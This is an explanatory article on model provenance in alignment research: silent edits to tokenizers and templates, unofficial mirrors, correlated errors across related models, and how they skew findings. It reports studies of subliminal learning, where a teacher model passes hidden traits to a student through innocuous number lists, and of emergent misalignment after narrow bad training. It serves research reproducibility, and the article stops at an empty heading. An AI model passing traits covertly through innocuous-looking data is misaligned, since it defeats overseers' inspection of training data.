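# Model Checkpoint Provenance and Silent Changes as Threats to Alignment Research

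## What identifies a model, and how its files can change

Model provenance is the record of where an AI model's files came from, how they were made and what has been done to them since. It matters to alignment research, the study of whether AI systems behave as people intend, because the results of an experiment on a language model are about one particular system. Papers often identify that system in a single sentence, such as "we used Llama 7B".

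That sentence could describe many systems. Meta released a 7-billion-parameter Llama in February 2023 and a Llama 2 of the same size in July. Meta says the Llama 2 release includes both pre-trained and fine-tuned models, which makes three official sets of weights. Other people also publish compressed versions, versions with extra training and exact copies. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 language models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and traced them to 299 base models.

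The most damaging confusion is often between a base model and an instruction-tuned one. Developers make a base model by training it to predict the next word across a huge body of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a later generation, describes a second stage that tunes the model to follow instructions and match human preferences. A base model may respond to a question with more questions, while the tuned model answers or refuses. Much of this tuning uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the first model so that the second model scores its answers highly.

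### The parts that fix a model's behaviour

Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a saved set of them is a checkpoint. To run them, a program also needs a configuration file that specifies the model's architecture. One command in Hugging Face's Transformers library fetches both, and Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the command uses weights in the newer safetensors format where they are available. A repository can hold the weights in two formats, so which file a researcher runs depends partly on the loading program.

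The tokenizer converts text into the numbered units, or tokens, that a model reads, and converts tokens back into text. It also adds special tokens that mark structure, such as the beginning of a text, rather than words. When Llama 3 came out in April 2024, its tokenizer on Hugging Face failed to add that opening token. pcuenq, a Hugging Face employee, proposed a repair in *Update post-processor to add bos*. A user who tried it reported that it fixed fine-tuning of the base model, which had produced a high training loss and an infinite gradient (the quantity that sets the size of each training step). The user had already tried the setting that should have added the token, but it had no effect in their training software. pcuenq made the matching change to the 70-billion-parameter model on 23 April. Three months later, lysandre (2024) made a similar repair to Llama 3.1 in *Update tokenizer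 to prepend special token*, dated 24 July, one day after the date on Meta's paper.

A chat template wraps a conversation in the markers that a chat model learned during training. It may also insert a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's messages. Templates contain mistakes too. In *Update for correct tool use system prompt*, ricklamers questioned whether the official Llama 3.1 template gave the model the right instructions for using outside tools, and the template's author agreed to look into it. After Meta's repository adopted a revised template, SebastianBodza updated one compressed copy of the model to match in *Update tokenizer_config.json*. A maintainer replied that the other copies still needed the update.

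Sampling defaults also affect a model's output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running it draws one. The temperature sets how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and top_p cuts off the unlikely ones. Developers put recommended values in a file named generation_config.json. *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?*, a help page from the hosting company Together AI, lists a temperature of 0.6 and a top_p of 0.9 for Llama 3.3 70B. Not every program reads the file. vLLM, a popular program for running models, did not apply the recommended values unless the user asked for them, in the version described in its *Offline Inference With Default Generation Config* page. Two groups can therefore sample the same weights differently even if neither changes the settings.

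Developers commonly publish weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization rounds them to lower precision, often 4 or 8 bits, to save memory and cost, which slightly alters the model's calculations. Precision can also change when the files do not. The Transformers library long loaded weights as 32-bit numbers by default, but version 5 switched to the precision in the model's configuration. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, count quantization, hardware and software versions among the substantial sources of irreproducible results. They add that providers of closed models, which run only on the provider's machines, rarely disclose these details.

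Owners can and do edit files on model-sharing sites after release. *meta-llama / Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct*, a listing by the security company Protect AI, reproduces the history of an official Llama 3 repository, including 17 changes made after the model files were uploaded. Judging by their titles, six changed something that can affect the output: the tokenizer twice, the sampling defaults twice, the chat template once and the configuration once. No title mentions new weights. Two researchers who downloaded "Llama 3 8B Instruct" a year apart probably had the same weights, but other files that can affect the output were different.

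### Ways of naming a model

A revision is one recorded state of a repository. The table runs from the weakest way of naming a model to the strongest.

| Name | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Family name | Llama 3 8B | Base or instruction-tuned; the official files or a copy |
| Repository | meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The revision |
| Branch or tag | The same repository, branch "main" | Where the branch pointed on the day of download |
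| Commit | The same repository, commit a8977699… | Which of its files the program loaded, and the software |
| File hash | The SHA-256 value of one weights file | The other files, and the software |

A repository name identifies who published the files, but the publisher chooses the rest of the name freely. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *I see models being a whole other thing*, give the example of a Meta model whose name, nllb, marks a new tokenizer and does not match the architecture in its configuration. Few names include a version number. Ajibode and colleagues found one in only 3,471 of 52,227 model names (6.64%), although the repositories' histories contained 524,419 changes to weights files. They counted each of these changes as a potential version but acknowledge that the effect on behaviour may vary, so the total is not a count of new models. The paper's abstract gives 40.87%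 as the share of weight changes that version names miss, but according to its own breakdown, that figure is the share of all file changes that involved weights files.

A branch is a label that can move from one version of a model's files to another. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* states that the download function fetches the latest version on the "main" branch unless the user specifies another. If the owner has changed a file since the last download, requesting the latest version downloads the new file, according to *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*. An unedited script can thus load different files on its second run without giving an error. Owners can also move tags, though by convention they don't.

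A commit identifier is a 40-character string that specifies the version of every file in the repository at one moment. Two commits can contain the same model. The worked example in Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* has two commits with different README files and the same 321-megabyte weights file. The file's hash, a short value computed from its contents, shows that the weights are the same, because in practice the hash changes whenever the contents do. Identical weights saved in two file formats have different hashes, so a different hash does not always mean different weights.

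Some papers do record this. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026), a study of network software, lists the repository, precision, commit and download date for each of its 15 models. But it gives only the first seven characters of each commit, and Hugging Face's download function requires the full string, so anyone repeating the work has to look up the rest. Twelve of the repositories belong to Unsloth, which republishes other developers' models in converted form. The commit identifies the Unsloth file used, but doesn't show whether the conversion was faithful. A hash also doesn't show that a file was correct to begin with, because a corrupted checkpoint has a valid hash too, as with the open research model Pythia 2.8B.

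Users of a closed model have no files to hash, and they request the model by name. The name may be an alias, such as "gpt-4o", which the provider can point to a newer version, or a snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which is a dated version that is supposed to stay fixed. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) ran an automated checker over 200 open-source programs that call language models. It flagged 72 for not fixing the model version and 73 for leaving the temperature unset. Because these are software projects and not research papers, the figures are better evidence of programmers' habits than of an error rate in science. A snapshot is the better choice, but users have to trust the provider to keep it fixed. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that offered exact versions, lasting access to them and assurances that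 both could be trusted.

### What counts as silent drift

Silent drift is an unannounced change in which model a fixed name refers to, or in how that model behaves. Several other problems look like silent drift to users.

Run-to-run randomness is the easiest to confuse with drift. A model that samples its answers will give different ones to the same question, and Michaelov and colleagues note that closed providers do not offer fully deterministic output at any setting. Drift changes the probabilities from which the answers are sampled, while randomness leaves them fixed. Repeating a question many times on one day measures the randomness, but detecting drift requires comparing answers across dates.

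Retirement is a different problem. After a provider withdraws a model, as announced, nobody can repeat the old experiments, though the published results may still be right about that model. This has happened with two versions of GPT-3.5 that researchers compared in 2023. Leakage of test questions into training data is a separate problem, in which researchers have exactly the model they name, but its score overstates its ability because its training data included the answers.

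Changes to what surrounds the weights, such as the system prompt, are harder to classify. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to build a weapon in Minecraft. At temperature zero, used to keep randomness out, the model fully refused 38% of the questions with Meta's original system prompt and 14% with no system prompt. Adding a safety prompt to a Mistral model raised its full refusals from 0.8% to 9.6%. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) also found that changing only the system prompt could raise or lower refusals substantially. In each comparison the weights, and therefore their hash, stayed the same.

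Under the definition, such a change is drift if it reaches users through a fixed name, because the behaviour behind that name has changed. It is silent if users are not notified. Meta publicly recommended dropping the Llama 2 prompt after criticism that included an early version of Röttger and colleagues' paper, so that change was not silent. Even so, a paper that omits which prompt it used has a gap in its provenance. The later edits to Llama 3's template and tokenizer fit the definition better. Anyone can find them in the commit history, but a researcher who loads the model by name gets no warning.

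The other awkward case is identical files run in different software. If a research group upgrades Transformers and its model now runs at 16-bit precision instead of 32-bit, the group has changed its own set-up, and the remedy is to record the software version. If a hosting company makes the same upgrade without telling anyone or changing the model's name, its customers face silent drift, because the definition covers behaviour as well as files, and the files' hash will still match.

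Alignment research is especially exposed to silent changes because what it measures can change while benchmark scores stay the same. If a model answers 70% of a 1,000-question test correctly, sampling error alone is about 1.4 percentage points, so the loss of an output that appears in 0.1% of responses will not show in the score. Even someone looking for the loss would struggle to detect it, because 1,000 new responses will contain no instance about 37% of the time even if the rate has not changed. Refusals depend heavily on the system prompt, as the Llama 2 figures show, but changing the prompt may barely affect scores on tests of arithmetic or general knowledge. Internal activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads, are even more sensitive. One extra token at the beginning of a text moves every later token along by one place, so a researcher who reads activations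 at a fixed position will get those of a different token.

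## How a wrong model file produces a wrong finding

An experiment supports a claim about a model only if that model, or one close enough to it, produced the data. Michaelov and colleagues describe this as an implicit assumption in research on language models: what a model M did in the past is informative about anything that carries the same label. The argument from a mismatch to a false finding has three premises:

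1. A paper attributes a finding to model M.
2. The data came from M′, which differs from M in its weights, tokenizer, chat template or some other artifact.
3. M and M′ differ on the quantity that the paper measured.

The finding may therefore be false of M, or true of it by luck. Using an unverified copy of a model is an exposure, and any difference between the copy and the original is a fault. A fault distorts the finding only if it affects the measured quantity enough to change the conclusion.

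Researchers can dismiss a difference between two models as too small to matter if they have measured it on the quantity in question. If a compressed copy refuses one percentage point more often than the original, compression can't explain a 20-point effect. How small the change looks in the files is a poor guide, because a small change can have a large effect. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models so that it came to favour wolves. When they asked about its favourite animal under Qwen's two-sentence default system prompt, which had also been present in training, 50.4% of its answers mentioned a wolf. With the same weights and an empty system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, against 8.9% for the model before training.

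When only some of the data came from the wrong model, the errors average out only if the baseline and the treatment draw on the same mixture of models. The measured effect is then a weighted average of the effects in the two models, so a treatment that does nothing to either will show no effect. The absolute rates will still be wrong for M.

Researchers can also argue that the effect is robust and would appear in any similar model. For some claims that is enough. Michaelov and colleagues accept even closed models for existence proofs, because a single system that does something shows that it can happen. If a paper claims only that some language model lied in a test, the claim is still true if the model was mislabeled. The label matters much more if the paper claims that a named model lies 12% of the time, lies more than its rival, or lies because of how its developer trained it. Those claims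 need evidence from the right model or from trials on other models, and such trials are weaker evidence if the models share an ancestor.

### Wrong causes, invented effects and hidden effects

A mismatch can lead a researcher to attribute a real behaviour to the wrong cause, report an effect that does not exist, or miss one that does. It can also produce a false replication, in which several related models seem to confirm a finding independently.

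Suppose a paper compares a base model with one labelled as RLHF-trained, finds that the second gives less varied answers, and attributes the difference to RLHF. If the second model was trained some other way, the measurement is accurate but the explanation is wrong. This happened with OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Larger samples and exact repetitions don't correct the error, because they test the same model under the same wrong label.

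A change in the mix of models between two runs is enough to produce a false effect. Suppose a researcher tests whether a new instruction makes a model flatter its users, but the provider serves two different models under one name, from endpoints A and B. Flattery appears in 10% of responses from endpoint A and 40% of responses from endpoint B, with or without the instruction.

| Run | Share from A | Share from B | Expected rate of flattery |
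|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% |
| Treatment | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31% |

The researcher sees a 15-point effect, although the instruction did nothing. The effect is the change in A's share (50 points) multiplied by the gap between the endpoints (30 points). With 1,000 responses in each run, the standard error of the difference is √(0.16 × 0.84/1,000 + 0.31 × 0.69/1,000), or about 1.9 percentage points. The effect is about 8 standard errors from zero, and researchers commonly treat 2 as good evidence. With 10,000 responses per run, it would be about 25. Collecting more data makes the mistake look more certain because the standard error covers chance variation in a sample of responses but not a change in which model is responding.

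The endpoints here are hypothetical, but a researcher who reaches an open model such as DeepSeek R1 through a service that forwards requests to several hosts could face the same problem. Sending baseline and treatment requests in random order would usually solve it, since both would then reach endpoint A equally often on average. Random ordering would not help if the provider routed requests by something the treatment changes, such as prompt length. Repeating the whole experiment on several days is a useful check, because the share of requests reaching each endpoint would probably vary, and the apparent effect would vary with it.

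A fault that affects only the baseline can also create or inflate an apparent effect. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined experiments that trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics by rewarding their answers. Some of these were base models, which had not been trained on the official chat template. Applying the template substantially lowered their scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, before the reward training began. Wu and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent gain came from the models adapting to the template and recovering the scores they could already reach without it.

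Mixing two endpoints can just as easily hide a real effect. Suppose the instruction adds 15 percentage points at both, raising A from 10% to 25% and B from 40% to 55%, and A supplies 30% of the baseline samples and 80% of the treatment samples. The baseline rate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%, and the treatment rate is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 55% = 31%, so the researcher reports that the instruction is harmless. Missing a real effect is arguably the worse mistake in safety testing, because few people recheck a reassuring result. Nief and colleagues' wolf experiment shows how this mistake might arise in practice. Someone who tested their model with software that left out the default system prompt would find 12.9% and could easily decide that the training had barely worked.

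### False replication

The usual protection against a fault in one model is to test several. How much this helps depends on how closely their results are correlated. Suppose each of n models gives an estimate with variance σ², and every pair of estimates has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m independent models it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative:

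m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five models with a correlation of ρ = 0.8 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent models. Twenty are hardly better, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 1.25.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models, from seven families, that classified the relationship between pairs of sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found an error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. At those values, five models from one family are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and five from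 different families to only 2.1.

A correlation of 0.8 is therefore at the high end. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, but forecasting raises the figure because any two forecasters who give an event a 70% chance make the same error when it doesn't happen. These studies also measure errors on individual questions, while replication depends on the correlation between the sizes of an experimental effect in different models, which could be higher or lower.

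Shared ancestry is one reason language models make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against 13% by chance. Having the same developer was associated with about 7 more percentage points of agreement, and having the same base architecture with about 8. On a second set of questions, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions both missed. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them. A researcher who chose that pair for variety could not have predicted the overlap from the models' names.

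In other cases the connection is public but easy to miss. NVIDIA sells its Nemotron models under its own name, but it built some of them on Alibaba's Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama weights and some on its own. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a report by Cisco and the company VAIL, tested whether this ancestry was still detectable by finding each Nemotron model's closest matches in a catalogue of models. For Nemotrons built on Qwen weights, Qwen models made up 20.9% of the closest matches when Cisco compared weights, 1.74 times their share of the catalogue (12.0%). When VAIL compared behaviour, using a larger catalogue, they made up 28.1%, 1.89 times their share (14.9%). For Nemotrons built on Llama weights, Qwen models made up 0.0% of the matches in Cisco's comparison and 3.9% in VAIL's.

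Both companies are vendors reporting on their own tools, and Cisco used the results to advise businesses to check the lineage of the models they deploy. The report acknowledges that several Nemotrons are variants from one development series, so its margins of error may be too narrow. It also acknowledges that models can resemble each other without sharing weights, for example because they share training data. The documentation that the report used to sort the models is stronger evidence. It lists AceReason-Nemotron-7B as a further-trained version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has Qwen weights. A paper that tested these two models and a Qwen model could name three developers in two countries, even though all three models would descend from Alibaba's.

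Research on rewards for mathematical reasoning shows how evidence drawn mostly from one model family can mislead. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Wu and colleagues list other studies that reported large gains on Qwen2.5 with little or no supervision, for example by rewarding a model for being confident. Each seemed to add support for the idea that a model can improve at mathematics with hardly any outside feedback, but the methods did not carry over to Llama or to OLMo, an open research model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that incorrect rewards also raised the scores of Qwen3-8B, while those of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 stayed low, so testing a newer Qwen model would not have exposed the problem.

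Wu and colleagues attribute Qwen's gains from random rewards to memorised test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model could do this for any problem in a set released after Qwen2.5. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Checking the Checkers* still treats the question as open, partly because another study found gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family. Whatever the cause, the mistake was to count results from related models as separate confirmations, which can happen even when the models are labelled accurately.

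### Subliminal learning

Ancestry can also be what an experiment measures. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything other than numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often named the teacher's animal as its favourite. They found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5 7B, but reported that it required the teacher and student to share a base model. Their theoretical explanation is that training on the teacher's outputs makes a student more like the teacher if both started from the same weights, even when the outputs are unrelated to the trait.

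An error about ancestry could reverse the result. If the student's files actually came from another model family, the experiment would probably fail, and the researcher might conclude that the trait does not spread. If two supposedly unrelated models had a common ancestor, the trait might spread between them, and this would look like transfer across families.

Later work found that the dependence on ancestry is a matter of degree. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with 160-million-parameter versions of the open model Pythia, varying the random starting weights and the order of the training data. They scored each student by the probability it gave to the teacher's animal, and trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model.

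| What teacher and student shared | Students that scored above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer took place in every condition, so a shared starting point is not necessary, but it made the effect much larger when students learned from the teacher's numbers. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

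Larger models show a similar pattern for skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6 teacher trained to count letters passed on some of this ability through its answers to ordinary instructions. A student with the same base model gained 16.8 percentage points, or 32.5 in a modified version of the experiment. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. The family name doesn't establish ancestry here either, since some Nemotrons have Qwen weights. Transfer may also occur between models that are only closely related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two OLMo 3 models, one tuned to follow instructions and one to reason at length. The internal direction representing a trait in one model helped predict the numbers the other produced under the same trait, but this did not hold across families.

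A failed transfer does not prove that two models are unrelated, because training settings also affect transfer. Nief and colleagues attributed subliminal learning entirely to LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additions to them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) refuted this. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest LoRA additions named the cat 87% of the time, while a student whose weights were all retrained did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full retraining also transferred the preference strongly. The paper also found weak transfer between different base models.

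Tang and colleagues were nearly misled about ancestry themselves. They had planned to use models from *PolyPythias* (2025), a public collection of Pythia models trained from different random seeds. Three of the 160-million-parameter models were labeled "weight-seed", which should have meant they had the original Pythia's data order but different initial weights. Their step 0 files did differ from the original's, but their weights at step 1 were exact copies of the original's, and the finished models were trained from those copies. Comparing only the finished models would not have revealed this, because by then they were about as far from the original as models trained on differently ordered data.

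A study that used these files to test whether initial weights matter would have compared four models with the same initial weights. If the models behaved alike, the study would have counted one starting point as four and reported a false replication. Tang and colleagues avoided this by training two new models with different initial weights, which produced the 16% in the table. They also retrained the original Pythia with the same seeds and training software version, but on different hardware. Traits passed between this rerun and the original only about as well as between models trained on their data in different orders, so a model rebuilt from the same recipe could not replace the original checkpoint in this experiment.

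## Unofficial copies and faulty tokenizers

In early 2023, researchers who wanted to run Meta's first LLaMA model had to apply to Meta for permission, accept a non-commercial licence, and convert the files they received into the format that Hugging Face's Transformers library reads. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a study of hidden marks in generated text, used the 7-billion-parameter weights, which the researchers downloaded from a link Meta had emailed them and then converted. Other people avoided both the application and the conversion by downloading a mirror, a copy published by someone other than the developer.

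### The decapoda-research copy

An account named decapoda-research published one such mirror, already converted, on 5 March 2023. A duplicate published by baffo32 (2023), *decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf*, preserves its early history. The user dustydecapod uploaded the first conversion on 5 March, deleted it on 8 March with the note "remove previous, unreliable conversion", uploaded a replacement the same day, and changed the generation settings on 9 March. Two people who downloaded the model by name a week apart could therefore have received different conversions.

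The replacement also raised doubts. In *Different results with llama-7b weights*, dcaffo ran the prompt "Hello my name is" on the decapoda copy and another mirror, huggyllama/llama-7b, with the same configuration. The huggyllama copy produced a normal sentence about a 20-year-old student named Katie, while the decapoda copy produced "Hello my name is" six times. dcaffo asked whether the huggyllama weights were Meta's originals or had been fine-tuned. A reply suggested that decapoda's conversion was out of date, but said random sampling might also explain the difference.

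The thread doesn't establish the cause, and one output from each copy isn't enough to determine it. Selecting the most likely token at every step in both copies would have removed the randomness. Comparing the two sets of weights number by number would have shown whether the conversions differed.

The tokenizer settings are a better-documented problem. Models trained from the decapoda copy have settings files with empty entries for three special tokens: beginning of text, end of text (EOS) and unknown text. Other mirrors soon appeared with repairs. One, from the user yahma, reproduces Meta AI's *LLaMA Model Card* (2023) below a note that this conversion, made on 8 April, "should resolve the EOS token issues". Its page showed 23,447 downloads in one month and listed 35 models fine-tuned from the copy.

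In *fix: LlamaTokenizerFast to AutoTokenizer at flash_llama.py*, a contributor to Hugging Face's model-serving program added a fallback way to load tokenizers for models with Llama's structure but a different tokenizer. The contributor cited the decapoda copy as a model that should still use the ordinary Llama loader, because the copy's configuration named that loader.

### How an empty setting keeps a model from stopping

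A chat model learns in training to produce an end-of-text token at the end of an answer, and the program running the model stops when that token appears. If the training examples lack the token, the model cannot learn to end its answers this way.

Stanford's Alpaca project, which fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, shows how the omission can happen. A contributor to its code reported that a model trained with it never produced the end token and kept writing until it reached the length limit. In a pull request, a proposed change to the code, the contributor traced the problem to empty token settings. The failure has five steps:

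1. The training program checks whether the tokenizer lacks any special tokens, so that it can add standard ones. It treats a token as missing only if its value is None, Python's marker for "no value".
2. An empty string is a value, so the program concludes that the end token exists and adds nothing.
3. The program attaches the end token to every example answer. Attaching an empty string leaves the answer as it was.
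4. Training raises the probability of whatever token comes next in the examples. The end token never comes next, so nothing raises its probability.
5. When someone uses the model, it completes its answer and goes on writing.

The contributor then changed the code, retrained the model, and found that it produced the end token correctly. Because of that test, this explanation is much better supported than either guess about dcaffo's repeated phrase.

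LLaMA's tokenizer converts "Hello this is a test" into the numbers 15043, 445, 338, 263 and 1243, one for each word. The beginning token is 1 and the end token is 2. The table shows the model's input for this sentence as a training example, with one setting changed at a time.

| Setting | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1, 15043, 445, 338, 263, 1243, 2 |
| Empty end token | 1, 15043, 445, 338, 263, 1243 |
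| End token in the beginning token's place | 2, 15043, 445, 338, 263, 1243, 2 |
| Beginning token added twice | 1, 1, 15043, 445, 338, 263, 1243, 2 |

With the correct setting, the model learns that token 2 can follow "test". With the empty one, it learns nothing about what follows.

The empty entries spread with the files. The settings of alpaca-native, a public model in the Alpaca style, contain a file path from its trainer's computer. The path includes the name of the decapoda copy and a commit hash beginning 5f98eef, which corresponds to the state of the files on 9 March in baffo32's history. InstructScore, a model that grades generated text, has the same commit in its settings and the same three empty entries. The path identifies the parent model more exactly than most papers do, though neither developer seems to have left it there as a record.

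Either model may have learned to stop despite the empty entries, because its training program could have added token 2 by its number. usoni1 proposed filling in the entries for alpaca-native. This would specify which token programs should stop at, but a model that never learned to produce that token would still keep generating text. The proposal also seems to introduce an error, a stray slash in the name of the unknown-text token.

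A model that keeps writing after its answer can distort a safety measurement. Suppose it gives a harmless answer, then writes ten more passages before reaching the length limit. A second model, acting as judge, marks the whole response harmful if any passage looks harmful. If each extra passage has an independent 2% chance of being marked, the judge will mark 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of these responses as harmful. A researcher comparing this model with one that stops properly could easily attribute the difference to its training data. Cutting every response at the end of the first answer would remove most of the difference.

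### Faults at the beginning of a text

An error in the beginning token changes the prompt, so it can spoil the output of a well-trained model. In *Wrong bos_token in special_tokens_map.json*, brandonglockaby reported such an error in StableVicuna, a chat model derived from LLaMA. The Transformers library put the end token at the front of every input, as in the table's third row, and he or she described the resulting text as terrible. Ooba, a popular chat interface, happened to trim the input in a way that hid the problem, so two people with identical files could have disagreed about whether the model worked. The repository's owner quickly corrected the file.

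The opposite mistake is to add the beginning token twice, which happens when the tokenizer adds one and the training program adds another. To prevent this, torchtune, a training library from PyTorch, first tokenizes an empty text. If the result contains a beginning token, the tokenizer adds one automatically, so torchtune doesn't add its own.

Official software has had similar faults. Transformers has two kinds of tokenizer, "slow" and "fast", and can convert slow ones into fast ones. In March 2024 ArthurZucker, in *Slow to Fast better support*, changed the conversion for Llama tokenizers to handle the beginning, end and unknown-text tokens correctly. Anyone who converted a tokenizer with customised special tokens in the year between the decapoda upload and this change could have met the problem without using a mirror.

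### Alignment experiments that used copies

Some alignment papers state that they used an unofficial copy of LLaMA. *Emulated Disalignment* (2024) links its "Llama-1-7b" to the huggyllama copy, which wrote normal text for dcaffo. Its Llama 2 models come from Meta's own repositories, but Meta had no such repositories for the first LLaMA. Its "Alpaca-7b" is a reproduction by the research group PKU-Alignment, although the accompanying description cites the original Stanford work. Using these two unofficial models exposed the paper to possible faults in them, but there is no sign that either was faulty.

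Other code doesn't make clear which copy of a model it uses. *Inference-Time Intervention* is a method for making a model more truthful by shifting its activations in a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It raised Alpaca's truthfulness score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The instructions in likenneth's *honest_llama*, the method's code repository, refer to the model only as "llama_7B". The choice of copy could matter here because the method records activations and then changes them, and both steps depend on which tokens the model reads.

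Justin Ji repeated the method on a range of Llama models in August 2024, after the release of Llama 3. This tested whether the method works on later models, but it couldn't show whether the original figures depended on the copy of LLaMA used. A month later the repository's maintainers switched to a different library for editing activations and suggested the older scripts for anyone replicating the original paper. Nobody appears to have re-run this study or *Emulated Disalignment* on a second copy of LLaMA to see whether the results changed.

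It can be hard to tell afterwards whether using an unofficial copy of a model affected a result, as a failed replication from 2025 shows. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. EleutherAI's *Qwen-Coder-Insecure* repeated the training on Unsloth's copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one of the models in the original work. The new model gave no misaligned answers to the original questions, "for reasons we don't currently understand".

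Unsloth's copy may have differed from Alibaba's, but that could explain the disagreement only if the two teams started from different copies. The original researchers' model card, *Qwen Coder Insecure*, gives the starting model's name but not whose upload they used. Featherless, a hosting company, lists Unsloth's copy as the model's starting point. A vendor's description is weak evidence, but if it is right, both teams started from the same repository and the choice of mirror can't explain the disagreement. They could still have downloaded different revisions.

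Other explanations are also plausible. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the original Qwen-Coder model was misaligned only 6% of the time and incoherent in 33% of its responses. At that rate of misalignment, a sample of 20 responses would contain no misaligned answer about 29% of the time, though a sample of 100 would almost always contain at least one. The amount of training also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and that stopping training early usually prevented it. To test the copy itself, someone would have to run the same training from Alibaba's files and from Unsloth's and compare the results.

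### Re-uploaded Llama and Qwen models

Safety researchers often want altered versions of models, and they depend on third-party uploaders for these, even though Meta and Alibaba now publish their own weights on Hugging Face. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a way of restoring safety to fine-tuned models, used 14 checkpoints based on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. Most are fine-tunes by outside groups and individuals, including a model with its refusals removed from an account named cazzz307. The study took each model's training method, dataset and safety notes from its model card, so its comparisons between kinds of training depend on the accuracy of the uploaders' descriptions.

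*Witness Overlap* (2026), a study of how to trace one model's descent from another, lists YipingZhang/Meta-Llama-3-8B as a fine-tuned version of meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3-8B. The names after the slash are identical, so anyone looking for a copy of Meta's base model could easily mistake the fine-tuned version for an unmodified copy.

Short names in a results table can cause the same confusion even in a careful paper. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests whether probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, can separate harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic. Its tables list "Llama 3.1 8B" and "Qwen 2.5 7B", but both are community versions that their publishers had altered to reduce refusals. Schwarz explains this in the text and gives the repository and revision of each.

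The probe on the altered Llama wrongly blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests. Someone reading only the table would attribute that figure to Meta's model. It may well hold for Meta's model too, since the probe on an unaltered Mistral 7B also blocked 69 of 70. But Schwarz did not test an unaltered Llama and acknowledges that the comparison can't isolate the effect of the alteration.

### Chat templates

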